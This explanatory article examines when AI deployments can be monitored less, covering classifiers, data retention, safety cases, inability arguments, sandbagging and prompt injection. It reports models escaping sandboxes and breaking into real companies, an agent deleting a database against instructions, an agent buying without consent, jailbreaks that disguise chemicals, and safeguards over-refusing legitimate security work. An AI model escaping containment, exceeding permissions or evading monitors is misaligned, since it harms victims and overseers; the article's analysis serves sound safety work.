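# When an AI deployment with no route to harm can be monitored less

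## What does it mean to monitor an AI system less because it has no route to harm?

AI developers check what people ask of their models and what the models do in response, but they monitor some uses less closely than others. If a developer judges that a use cannot lead to a particular harm, it may turn off some of the software that screens conversations, keep fewer records, or let the model act without human approval. How reasonable this is depends on the basis for that judgment.

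A large language model, a system that writes text and computer code on request, can be used as a public chatbot or as a document summariser inside an insurance firm. The chatbot is open to anyone who signs up, can search the web and open pages, and is run by a company that has little idea who is typing. The summariser runs on a closed network, where a program gives it one claim file at a time and a clerk reads the page of text it returns. Sooner or later somebody will ask the chatbot for help breaking into a stranger's server. The clerk cannot ask the summariser for this because it has no box to type in, and if the model somehow started an attack unprompted, it would have no connection to send it over. A filter for hacking requests is therefore useful on the chatbot but seems to add expense without benefit on the summariser.

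### Configurations, and the ways of watching them

The model is the same in both places, but the deployment configuration differs. A deployment configuration is one particular way of running a model, including its version, the safeguards around it, who uses it, which tools and network connections it has, what data it sees and what the operator logs. A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harm. Companies already offer one model in several configurations. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same day in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, but Anthropic released Fable to the general public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

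Monitoring means any check, by software or people, on the requests a model receives, the text it produces and the actions it takes while in use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists where an operator can place these checks: on the computing hardware, inputs, the model's internal computations, the intermediate reasoning that some models write before answering, and outputs.

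A real-time classifier is a second, usually smaller model that reads a conversation as it happens and can cut it off. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the company built these classifiers for its Claude Opus 4 model. Anthropic sorted uses of the model into prohibited ones, permissible ones that are close to a threat, and plainly permissible ones, and called the result a constitution. It used the constitution to generate artificial examples of each kind of use, then trained language models on those examples to block the prohibited uses and allow the others. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

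A classifier that sees only one side of a conversation is fairly easy to fool. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to a filter that read only the answer. The paper's replacement reads the question and answer together and works in two stages. A probe, which is a simple statistical test on numbers the model already computes while writing, screens all traffic with almost no extra computation. Only the exchanges it flags go to a slower, more accurate classifier. Because a flag from the probe leads to a second check rather than a refusal, the operator can set a low threshold for flagging.

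Offline monitoring is the review of stored conversations or agent logs after the event. It cannot stop anything as it happens, but because nobody is waiting for an answer, the operator can use a stronger model and look across many conversations at once. Some attacks are visible only across conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a single prompt in the hope that one gets through. Offline monitoring therefore depends on data retention, which means keeping prompts and outputs for some period. Under zero data retention, the provider does not keep them, so most offline monitoring becomes impossible. Some monitoring usually continues even then. Anthropic, for example, still keeps the results of its safety classifiers for customers with such agreements.

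People help with monitoring by reviewing what the software has flagged and by approving actions in advance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, considers human review potentially harder to exploit than automated checks, but it is slow, difficult to scale and can raise privacy concerns. Approval can be used with agents, which are models that carry out tasks through tools, for instance by running code or sending email. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers now require users to confirm an agent's plan before it acts.

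### Harm as a chain of steps

A route to harm, or hazard pathway, is the full series of steps by which a model in a given configuration could cause, or help cause, a specified harm. The chatbot's route to a break-in at another company might start when someone asks for one, or when the model drifts into one while pursuing another task. The model must be able to find a weakness, and it must not refuse. It also needs a tool that can run code or send traffic, the traffic must reach the target, the target must have a flaw, and the attempt must go unnoticed long enough to succeed. Every step is necessary, so removing the network connection blocks the route even if the model is able to find a weakness and does not refuse.

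A deployment with no route to one specified harm may still have a route to another. The insurance firm's summariser has no route to a break-in at a stranger's company, but it does have one to a fraudulent payout: a claimant can hide instructions in a file, the model can follow them and write a misleading summary, and the clerk can act on it. Giving the clerk a free text box would open another route, because someone who read the model's advice on growing a pathogen could remember it and use it outside the building. The lack of a network connection would not prevent that.

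Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) bases its case for the company's biological safeguards on the steps an attacker would have to complete. It assumes that an attacker would need answers to dozens of queries over weeks or months. Getting them would probably require a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets round a model's safeguards, that worked reliably across the whole subject. Anthropic put its main obstacles at that step. It read its own standard as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm, and rejected a stricter reading that would have required it to guard against every path, including quite improbable ones.

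### Absent, blocked or unlikely

A developer who decides that a deployment needs less monitoring may have any of three easily confused claims in mind.

A deployment has no route to harm only if some necessary step cannot happen, whatever the users or the model try. That normally takes a structural barrier, a feature of the system, such as a missing network connection, that makes a step impossible without relying on anyone's behaviour. A route is blocked rather than absent if every step could happen but another safeguard, such as a firewall or a refusal trained into the model, protects against one of them. A route may also be open but unlikely to be used, because the users are honest, the attack is laborious, or the model has shown no inclination to use it.

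If an AI system has no route to harm, turning off its monitor doesn't increase the risk. If a route exists but is usually blocked, turning off the monitor can let more harm through. Suppose a trained refusal stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, and a monitor catches nine in ten of the rest. One request in a thousand gets through with the monitor on, and one in a hundred with it off, although the refusal works as well as before. These numbers are hypothetical and assume that the refusal and the monitor fail independently. Bengio and colleagues point to research in which attacks designed to break each layer in turn defeated several layers at once. If a route is open but unlikely to be used, the monitor may be the only safeguard, and without it prevention depends entirely on users' good character.

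Many real exemptions rest on claims that harm is obstructed or unlikely. A trusted-user exemption, for example, lets a vetted customer use a model with some safeguards off. Anthropic grants these exemptions to organisations whose legitimate work its classifiers would otherwise block. The company judged it unlikely that an attacker would win approval as a trusted customer or steal a trusted customer's access key, because it vets customers, sets security requirements for them, watches for leaked keys and continues to monitor what they do. This argument is about likelihood and depends partly on monitoring, so it can't justify dropping the monitoring that remains. The same report treats theft of the model itself as very challenging for the vast majority of attackers, which is a claim that safeguards block the route. Anthropic leaves attacks that need only a short exchange with the model out of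 its main analysis because it thinks they are less likely, and it concedes that its protection against them is weaker.

The closest thing in these 2025 documents to a claim that no route to harm exists is about the model's ability. Anthropic reserved the right to turn the extra protections off if it determined that a model could not significantly help someone with basic technical training obtain or make such weapons. A model without that ability lacks one link in the route to harm. But Anthropic also wrote that tests for dangerous capabilities are inherently difficult, and it turned the protections on for Claude Opus 4 because it could not yet rule out that ability.

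Whether a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what a model's actions can reach, removes a step in the route to harm depends on how it is built. A sandbox with no physical connection to the outside does remove a step. If there is a connection controlled by software, the route is only blocked, and the software may have a flaw. According to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and reached the internet through a flaw previously unknown to the company.

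### Why developers want to monitor less

The computation that monitoring requires used to be a strong reason to do less of it. The first version of Anthropic's classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues presented in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that overheads of this size had limited the system's viability in deployment. Their two-stage design adds only about 1% to computation, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, and refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is also harder to beat, and testers found one high-risk vulnerability in more than 1,700 hours of attacks. Computation is therefore a much weaker reason to monitor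 less, at least for classifiers of this design, which guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It remains a stronger reason when a full-sized language model judges everything an agent does, because the computation and delay grow with every input the judge has to assess, as the Frontier Model Forum notes.

Wrongly blocked work is now the bigger problem. Anthropic's May 2025 report already showed the trade-off between stopping attacks and allowing harmless work. When attackers find a new jailbreak, the company can have a language model write many variations of it and retrain the classifier on them, which takes 30 to 40 minutes plus an hour or two of evaluation. In a test on stored attack data, this cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. It also raised the share of harmless requests wrongly blocked from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of graduate-level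 biology questions. Anthropic thought that training on more examples of harmless advanced biology could probably fix this.

Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Fable 5 and deliberately set them to flag some requests that it knew were probably benign, which it calls a safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the system sent almost all biology queries to a less capable model at launch. An update in August 2026 cut these diversions by about 85%, but queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Anthropic judged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. After researchers at Amazon found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards in June, Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests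 more often during routine coding and debugging.

Independent testers had the same problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a report in the newsletter The Batch, gives Fable 5 two scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. It scored 93.18%, but 55.56% when the safeguards interfered. The difference is a fair measure of how much a broad classifier hinders people who pose no danger, such as testers running a science exam. It also suggests that the 0.05% from Sonnet 4.5 is a poor guide to the strongest models.

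Monitoring also raises privacy concerns. Many firms in regulated industries must follow rules about who may see certain information, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports. A provider that stores such a firm's prompts becomes one more vendor for the firm to audit and to disclose to its own customers. But Anthropic argues that serious misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and discarding it at once will miss it. Both points seem right, and they conflict. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic as admitting that its decision to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI meanwhile previewed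 a safety system meant to work without retaining data.

The complaint that is hardest to dismiss came from a defender. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating an intrusion that turned out to be the work of the escaped OpenAI models. Its staff wanted AI to go through a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the intruder had touched, which meant submitting real attack commands and exploit code in bulk. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first tried commercial models, which blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. BTPM identifies those models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data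 and the stolen credentials in-house. Using AI let the company finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It added that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

The refusals had some justification. According to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), attackers in other recent breaches had tricked models into helping by passing their work off as legitimate defence. A classifier that sees only the text has little evidence for telling defenders from attackers, since a defender's log and an attacker's notes may contain the same commands. The configuration is more useful because it shows who is asking and for what. OpenAI acted on that within days by admitting Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. The case for helping Hugging Face was strong because misuse was unlikely, but a route to harm remained. A security team with a less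 restricted model could in principle attack someone, and so could a thief with the team's credentials.

### What goes when the monitor goes

Monitoring can stop harm, or give someone the chance to stop it, and it can reveal that an assumption about the deployment is false. If a route to harm really is absent, there is no harm along it to stop. Monitoring is still useful for testing that assumption, because an operator who believes that a step cannot happen has little other reason to look for it. For example, the insurance firm would learn from a single alert about outgoing traffic from its summariser that the network it thought was closed has an outside connection.

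Anthropic uses offline monitoring, which reviews conversations after they happen, to measure how often harmful ones get past its real-time classifiers and how often the classifiers block harmless ones. The company also learns about problems after release from sources such as a bug bounty, user feedback, and firms that watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Those sources depend on what people report or post, while offline monitoring examines the conversations themselves.

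Anthropic also learned that harm can go unnoticed for months when there is no signal of it. It believed that an outside firm had set up sealed environments for its cybersecurity tests, but the environments had internet access by mistake, and Claude models broke into three real companies. The earliest intrusion was in April 2026. BTPM reports that neither Anthropic nor the affected companies knew of the intrusions until July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its records.

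## How can a developer show that a route to harm is absent?

A developer can be wrong in believing that a deployment has no route to some harm, so it should support that belief with an argument that other people can check. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation write such arguments down as safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince them otherwise. Practitioners in other industries mostly think that safety cases work, but there is little empirical evidence for this, and critics think they can create false confidence. An argument that one route is absent covers only one harm in one deployment configuration, so it is much smaller than a full safety case,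 and reviewers have a better chance of finding any mistakes in it.

### The argument, step by step

1. Name the harm precisely enough to test. "Cyber misuse" is too vague. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, specify an attacker, a method and a target, for instance a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. If the worry is the model's own behaviour, the model takes the attacker's place.
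2. List the steps that the harm needs, including any alternative ways of completing each one.
3. Find a step that the configuration makes impossible. Every version of the route has to pass through it.
4. Show evidence that the step is impossible, taken from the running system as well as from its design.
5. State the conditions under which the evidence holds, such as the model version, the wiring and the list of users. In a sample safety case, Buhl and colleagues allow for a year of better prompting and supporting software and for some further training. Once the system has used up that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

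Alternatives are easy to miss, and Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, give arithmetic that shows why they matter. If an attack needs several steps in a row, its chance of success is a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the probability that a step succeeds, given that the earlier steps did. A route is absent only if at least one p is zero, which makes the whole product zero. If a p is small but not zero, it makes the product smaller but doesn't remove the route.

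The calculation changes when an attacker can complete a step in more than one way. If phishing gets an attacker into a network with chance a, and a software flaw does so with chance b, the chance of getting in is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), assuming the two are independent. With made-up values of 0.3 and 0.2, that comes to 0.44. Stopping all phishing lowers it only to 0.2. The paper makes the same point about biological weapons. An attacker could obtain a pathogen by synthesising it, taking it from a culture collection or clinical sample, or isolating it from the environment, so blocking one source does not rule out the step.

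### Where the missing step can lie

The step that cannot happen may involve the model's capability, a harmful user's access, hostile input, the model's tools and permissions, an outward connection, or a vulnerable target. Some of these are much easier to rule out than others.

It is easiest to show that tools and connections are absent, because these are physical or technical facts about the deployment. A model that only returns text to a screen cannot delete a file or send an email. But removing tools and connections only helps against harms that the model would carry out itself, or that need data to leave over a network. It does not stop a person from reading an answer and using it to cause harm.

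Hostile input is text from an outsider who wants to steer the model. A developer can rule it out if the operator writes everything the model reads, as when a company runs a model over its own product catalogue. Any system that reads letters, web pages or email from strangers could receive hostile input, even if its users are honest.

A developer will find it hard to rule out access by a harmful user wherever people can type to the model. Anterola and colleagues note that sophisticated attackers may get into a programme for trusted customers through front companies, compromised accounts, insiders or indirect purchase. Vetting makes this less likely, and the least skilled attackers will rarely pass it, but a harmful user could still get access.

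A developer should be most sceptical of the claim that there is no vulnerable target. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy without planting any way to break into it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network's research systems in every run they completed, doing their own security research and building or repairing their own tools. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to manage this.

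The result undermines the argument that a network is safe because nobody knows a way in, since AISI had not known of one either. It does not show that a model could get past a competent security team, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had automated protection but no human defenders, and its software lacked recent security patches.

Capability is the most attractive of the six steps to rule out because, unlike the other five, its absence would hold in every configuration. But it is difficult to prove that a model truly cannot do something.

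### How good the evidence is

A developer's basis for claiming that a route to harm is absent may be, from strongest to weakest, a structural barrier that has survived attack, a verified setting, a contract or policy, an instruction to the model, or an unexamined assumption.

A computer's lack of network hardware is a structural barrier. After the Zero Energy result, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommended a milder version, advising organisations to remove internet access from systems that do not need it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A structural barrier works even against attacks that nobody has thought of, because it does not depend on recognising them. It still needs testing, since people add maintenance links and wireless cards and then forget about them. The testers should start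 from the model's position. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on justifying the safety of advanced AI, requires testers who can compete with both the users and the AI systems at finding ways to cause harm. After Zero Energy, that probably means using a strong model as one of the testers.

A verified setting is a control in software, such as a firewall rule, that someone has checked on the running system. Checking the design is not enough. The National Cyber Security Centre had helped to review the security architecture of Zero Energy's simulated network, but a misconfigured router let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside it, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had kept internet access off throughout, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, so the error made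 the simulation easier but gave the models no way out of it. Even a correct check can go out of date, because an administrator can change a firewall rule in a minute.

A contract or policy prohibits certain actions. Most people comply, and the provider can cut off or sue those who don't, but every step of the route to harm is still possible.

An instruction to the model is weaker still, because the model may be what the developer is guarding against. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. In one, an AI system deleted an entire database despite instructions not to modify the code. In the other, a user asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, to find the cheapest option for a purchase, and it bought the item without asking. OpenAI had trained Operator to get consent before doing anything irreversible.

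An unchecked assumption is not evidence that a route to harm is absent, though it can feel like evidence. Such assumptions often concern another company's work. For example, Anthropic wrongly believed that an outside firm had sealed certain test environments.

An argument that a route to harm is absent is only as strong as the weakest evidence it depends on. For example, a server may have no network hardware, but if staff carry files away from it on memory sticks, the claim that no data can leave depends on the policy on memory sticks.

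### Arguing that the model is not capable

A claim about capability is usually called an inability argument, which Goemans and colleagues define as the claim that a system cannot do something even without any safeguards. They distinguish it from a control argument, that safeguards would stop the system, and a trustworthiness argument, that the system could cause the harm but consistently won't. *Safety Cases* says the inability claim should hold even if the developer published the model and removed every restriction. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes inability as the main argument developers had used until then to show that their systems could not cause a catastrophe.

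Goemans and colleagues show how the argument would work for cyberattacks. The developer starts with the easiest ways to cause serious harm, because a model too weak for those is probably too weak for harder ones. Testing an attack on a real power station would be unsafe, so the developer picks proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that need similar skills. Most are puzzles in which the model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string of text. The developer also needs to know how people of different skill levels score on the same puzzles. If a technical non-expert using the model still scores below a "cybersecurity apprentice", the model has not given that person a dangerous amount of help. *Safety Cases* adds that the model should fail even after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task.

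A model that succeeds at such a task has the ability, but a failure shows only that these testers did not get it to succeed with the tools and budget they had.

The budget, meaning how much text a model can process during a test, can make a large difference by itself. Anterola and colleagues cite tests on an older AISI range, a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails to finish the attack in a test might therefore finish it with a larger budget.

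Running too few trials can also make a model seem less capable than it is. A model that succeeds 25% of the time has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row, and one that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 60% chance. Anterola and colleagues list models that failed all ten runs as having a success rate below 5%, which ten runs alone cannot establish.

Goemans and colleagues describe other ways the argument can fail. A company that wants to release its model has an incentive to choose tasks that the model does badly. A hostile state may have better training material than the testers, such as a private database of software flaws, and could use it to bring out abilities that the testers missed. Goemans and colleagues recommend setting the danger threshold conservatively so that such errors do not matter much.

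A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Safety case template for frontier AI* considers it very unlikely that models of 2024 were capable of this. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed in certain conditions, and another team tried to identify them. Prompting did not reliably bring out the hidden ability, but training on a single correct demonstration of the task did. Training sometimes raised the scores of the normal models too, so a jump in score was poor evidence that a model had been sandbagging. This ambiguity matters little for an inability argument, because the developer needs to know how well the model can do, not why it did badly before. But researchers had altered these models to underperform, and training might work less well on a model that had learned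 to sandbag by itself.

Even a sound inability argument for one model may not hold for a newer one. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and a developer could have used that to argue that the model could not break into a well-defended network unaided. That argument would not have held for GPT-6 Astra. AISI also regards the newer models' results as a minimum, since better supporting software or a larger budget could improve them.

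An inability argument is still useful when a model falls far short of the ability an attack would require. If a small model fails at beginners' exercises even after fine-tuning and with a generous budget, a developer can reasonably conclude that it cannot run a sophisticated attack. The argument is weak for the strongest models, where developers would most like to use it. Developers also still need some monitoring. Goemans and colleagues accept that nobody can test for kinds of attack that do not exist yet. Their template therefore requires the developer to keep watching for new ones after release, revise the case if any appear, and be able to take the model offline quickly.

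### Limiting what the model can reach

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, study loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. Because researchers do not agree on which capabilities would lead to it, or at what level, Stix and colleagues focus mainly on three things that an operator can change today, rather than on the model's capability.

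The deployment context is what the system is used for and where it runs. A model that transcribes archive documents for an army is in a military environment but poses far less danger than one in a targeting system. Affordances are the model's resources and opportunities for affecting the world, such as internet access. Permissions are the actions it is authorised to take with them. A model with access to a social media site may be able to read posts but lack permission to publish them. If it had permission to publish but no access to the site, it could neither read nor publish posts.

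The paper applies this to an assistant that summarises and answers a person's email. The proposed design gives it the mail system, a calendar, the internet and the user's files, and lets it read, send and delete messages and download attachments. The developer can remove internet access, which the assistant does not need to answer email, and the ability to delete messages, since it can archive them instead. Access to all the user's files would let it attach a confidential document to a message, so the paper suggests limiting it to one folder that only the user can fill, or having the user approve each message before it is sent. The developer can also limit the calendar to showing when the user is busy, without the reason.

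This is a good way to find steps that an operator can remove with little loss, and it raises the question of which actions an agent may take without approval. But the paper says that its example leaves out attackers who send the assistant emails with hidden instructions. That omission is serious in a test of absence, because an assistant that reads strangers' messages, has access to private files and can send mail can take every step needed for data theft. Requiring the user's approval would block this route but not remove it.

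Restrictions on access may also hold less well as models improve. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* warns that arguments from missing affordances become harder to make as systems become more autonomous, because a system might acquire those affordances without anyone intending it. Stix and colleagues add that a future model might persuade its users to grant more access. A user can grant a permission with one click, whereas fitting a network card takes longer and colleagues are more likely to notice.

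### Estimating the harm when a route stays open

Many routes will turn out to be narrow but open. For these, Anterola and colleagues propose estimating the expected harm and comparing it with a limit. The expected yearly harm from one pathway is

N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the average damage when it does. The authors start from the baseline, which is the harm that would happen without AI, and work out how much AI adds on each pathway. They then multiply the added harm by an exposure value for the way in which the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's servers counts as 1, and other kinds of release count as more or less.

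One example estimates the harm from a model as capable at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. For ransomware against large companies, the estimate starts with 50,000 attempts a year and assumes that AI adds 10%, or 5,000. It assumes that 60% of the added attempts succeed, because Mythos Preview completed the 32-step network attack in six of ten runs. At an assumed $4 million per success, the added harm is $12 billion a year. The added harm across ten pathways totals $67.9 billion, compared with a baseline of about $500 billion.

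| Kind of release | Assumed exposure | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Model published for anyone to download | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

The proposed limit is $1 billion a year. The figure comes from a California law, SB 53, which applies it to the damage from a single incident, so the paper treats it as a rough reference point for a yearly total. The paper concludes that only internal use clearly falls below the limit. Access for trusted customers also comes out below it, but the paper would accept that result only if independent audits confirmed that identity checks, monitoring and protection against stolen accounts worked well enough. This caution is justified because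 trusted access would exceed the limit if the real exposure were a little over three times the paper's guess.

The paper stresses that its inputs are its authors' own illustrative estimates. They chose the ten baseline pathways to add up to $500 billion, a total that could be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion, and they have no measurements behind the exposure values. The result for internal use is close to an assumption, because the harm came out near zero after they set exposure near zero. The conclusion about public access is more robust, because the added harm is still $13.6 billion with the lowest baseline, but it leaves out any benefit that defenders get from AI. The paper gives no figure for biological weapons because its authors found too little evidence to calculate one.

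The method has a further consequence for anyone who wants to monitor less. The authors break exposure down as

s = A × C × T × D + L

Here A is how easily attackers get access, C is how much of the model's capability they can use, T is how much they can do with it in a given time, D is the chance that nobody detects them, and L is leakage. If monitoring catches nine misuses in ten, D is 0.1. Switching monitoring off raises D to 1 and makes the first part of the sum ten times larger. If leakage is negligible, the $0.32 billion for trusted customers becomes $3.2 billion. As with Anthropic's trusted-user exemptions, a risk that is low only because of monitoring does not justify removing the monitoring.

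The calculation also covers only people who misuse a model, and internal use has other risks. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring everything the model does in internal use, including its written reasoning, and an evaluation of its behaviour that the model has to pass before internal use begins. OpenAI would have little reason to take these precautions if keeping a model inside the company removed every route to harm.

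### A hospital summariser

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise long patient files. The model runs on a server in the building, and the only cables from the server lead to three terminals in a locked office. The model has no tools and can only put text on a screen. Staff the hospital has vetted log in with a password, scan one patient's file and type a request, such as "list the changes in medication". They can print the result. The server clears each file from the model's working memory before loading the next one and stores every conversation in a log that the model cannot open.

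The hospital might first consider an autonomous cyberattack, in which the model tries to break into a computer elsewhere. The model would have to run code or send traffic, and the traffic would need a way out. An inspector can confirm that the server has no other network hardware, and testers with full control of the server can try to reach the outside. If they fail, this route is absent, and the hospital has the strongest kind of evidence for that conclusion. The conclusion would still hold if the hospital upgraded to a more capable model. However, it depends on how the terminals are set up, because a terminal that also receives staff email would give the server a possible path to the internet.

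Data theft through a hostile document is more complicated. A referral letter from outside could contain hidden instructions to reveal other patients' records. The hospital can't rule out receiving such a letter, but the model has only one patient's file in front of it and no connection over which to send anything. This route to other patients' records is absent as long as the model cannot reach earlier files or the log, and someone has to verify the settings that prevent this. A smaller leak is still possible, because the letter could make the model add private details from elsewhere in the same patient's file to the summary, and a member of staff could then post the summary to whoever wrote the letter. The only safeguard against this is a policy of reading summaries carefully. Hidden instructions could also make the model leave out an allergy, but that is not data theft and needs a separate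 analysis.

For weapons advice to an insider, the missing network is irrelevant, as it was at the insurance firm, because an employee could read the answer and walk out. Anthropic was unsure whether a non-expert might get a usable plan quickly and then carry it out without the model. An employee with daily access could do that, or come back for guidance over several months. Vetting makes such an employee unlikely, but it is only a policy. Removing the box for typed requests would not close the route, because the employee could scan a written question. The hospital could instead choose a small model and show, with a wide margin, that it lacks the necessary knowledge. Otherwise the route is open, and the checks on weapons advice should stay.

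Someone with a stolen password can get past the vetting, but only at the three terminals where the system accepts it. A thief in another city therefore cannot use it, but somebody in the building who gets into the office can, and then has the same opportunities as the vetted insider. The hospital therefore needs records of who logged in and when, and someone has to look at them.

The hospital has to justify relaxing its checks separately for each harm. It can do without a second model that reads the summariser's reasoning for signs that it is planning to attack an outside computer, since no such attack could leave the server. It should be slower to remove a filter on requests for hacking code, because an employee could still cause a different harm by printing the code and using it at home. Stored conversations are useful against the insider, the thief and the hostile letter, so the absence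 of one route is not a reason to stop keeping them. Before switching off any check, the hospital has to list all the harms that the check guards against, test whether each one has a route, and then decide how serious a mistake would be.

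## When can an AI agent act without approval or review?

The hospital's summariser can only put text on a screen, but an agent with tools may run hundreds of commands in an afternoon. Its operator has to decide which of them can run before anyone reviews them. The simplest safeguard is a permission prompt, which stops the agent until the user approves or refuses its next action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could at first read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network.

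Frequent prompts slow the work down, and people begin to approve them without reading, a decline in attention called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless. Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users, but that doesn't explain why they got worse as they went on.

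Annoyed users also turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. At OpenAI, some employees using its programming agent, Codex, had given standing approval to every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. A strict approval rule can therefore lead to less oversight than a looser one that people leave switched on.

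### Prompt injection

An agent with an honest user can still receive instructions from someone else. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a document. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that this works because a language model receives the user's request and the material as one sequence of text, and cannot reliably identify which instructions to obey. Willison, who coined the term, distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, not the attacker.

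Developers have tried to filter out such instructions, but the filters work poorly against determined attackers. Willison's *Prompt injection* describes *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. In the original evaluations, almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences. When attackers could adapt to each defence over many attempts, more than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of them, and human attackers beat all 12.

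Newer models are harder to fool with prompt injection. In 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to extract a secret from his AI assistant by emailing it, and about 6,000 attempts failed. Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, sees this as a sign that training has helped. He still advises against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. A developer who wants to show that there is no route to harm therefore has to remove a step other than the model being fooled.

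### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

According to Willison, an attacker can steal data by planting instructions for an agent only if the agent combines three properties, which he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The untrusted content carries the instructions, the private data is what the attacker steals, and the external communication sends it to the attacker. If any one of the three is missing, this kind of theft fails, however readily the model follows the attacker's instructions.

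The outward connection is the easiest of the three to overlook. An agent can send data out by requesting a web page, loading an image or showing the user a link to click. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such attacks, and says the vendors usually fixed them by blocking the outward connection.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond theft. It also borrows from a rule for the Chromium browser, which tells programmers to combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version says that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

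- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something, for instance by deleting a file or making a purchase. If a task needs all three properties and the agent cannot start a new session with an empty memory, Meta's rule forbids it from working autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must provide "another reliable means of validation".

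Meta gives three hypothetical agents that satisfy the rule in different ways.

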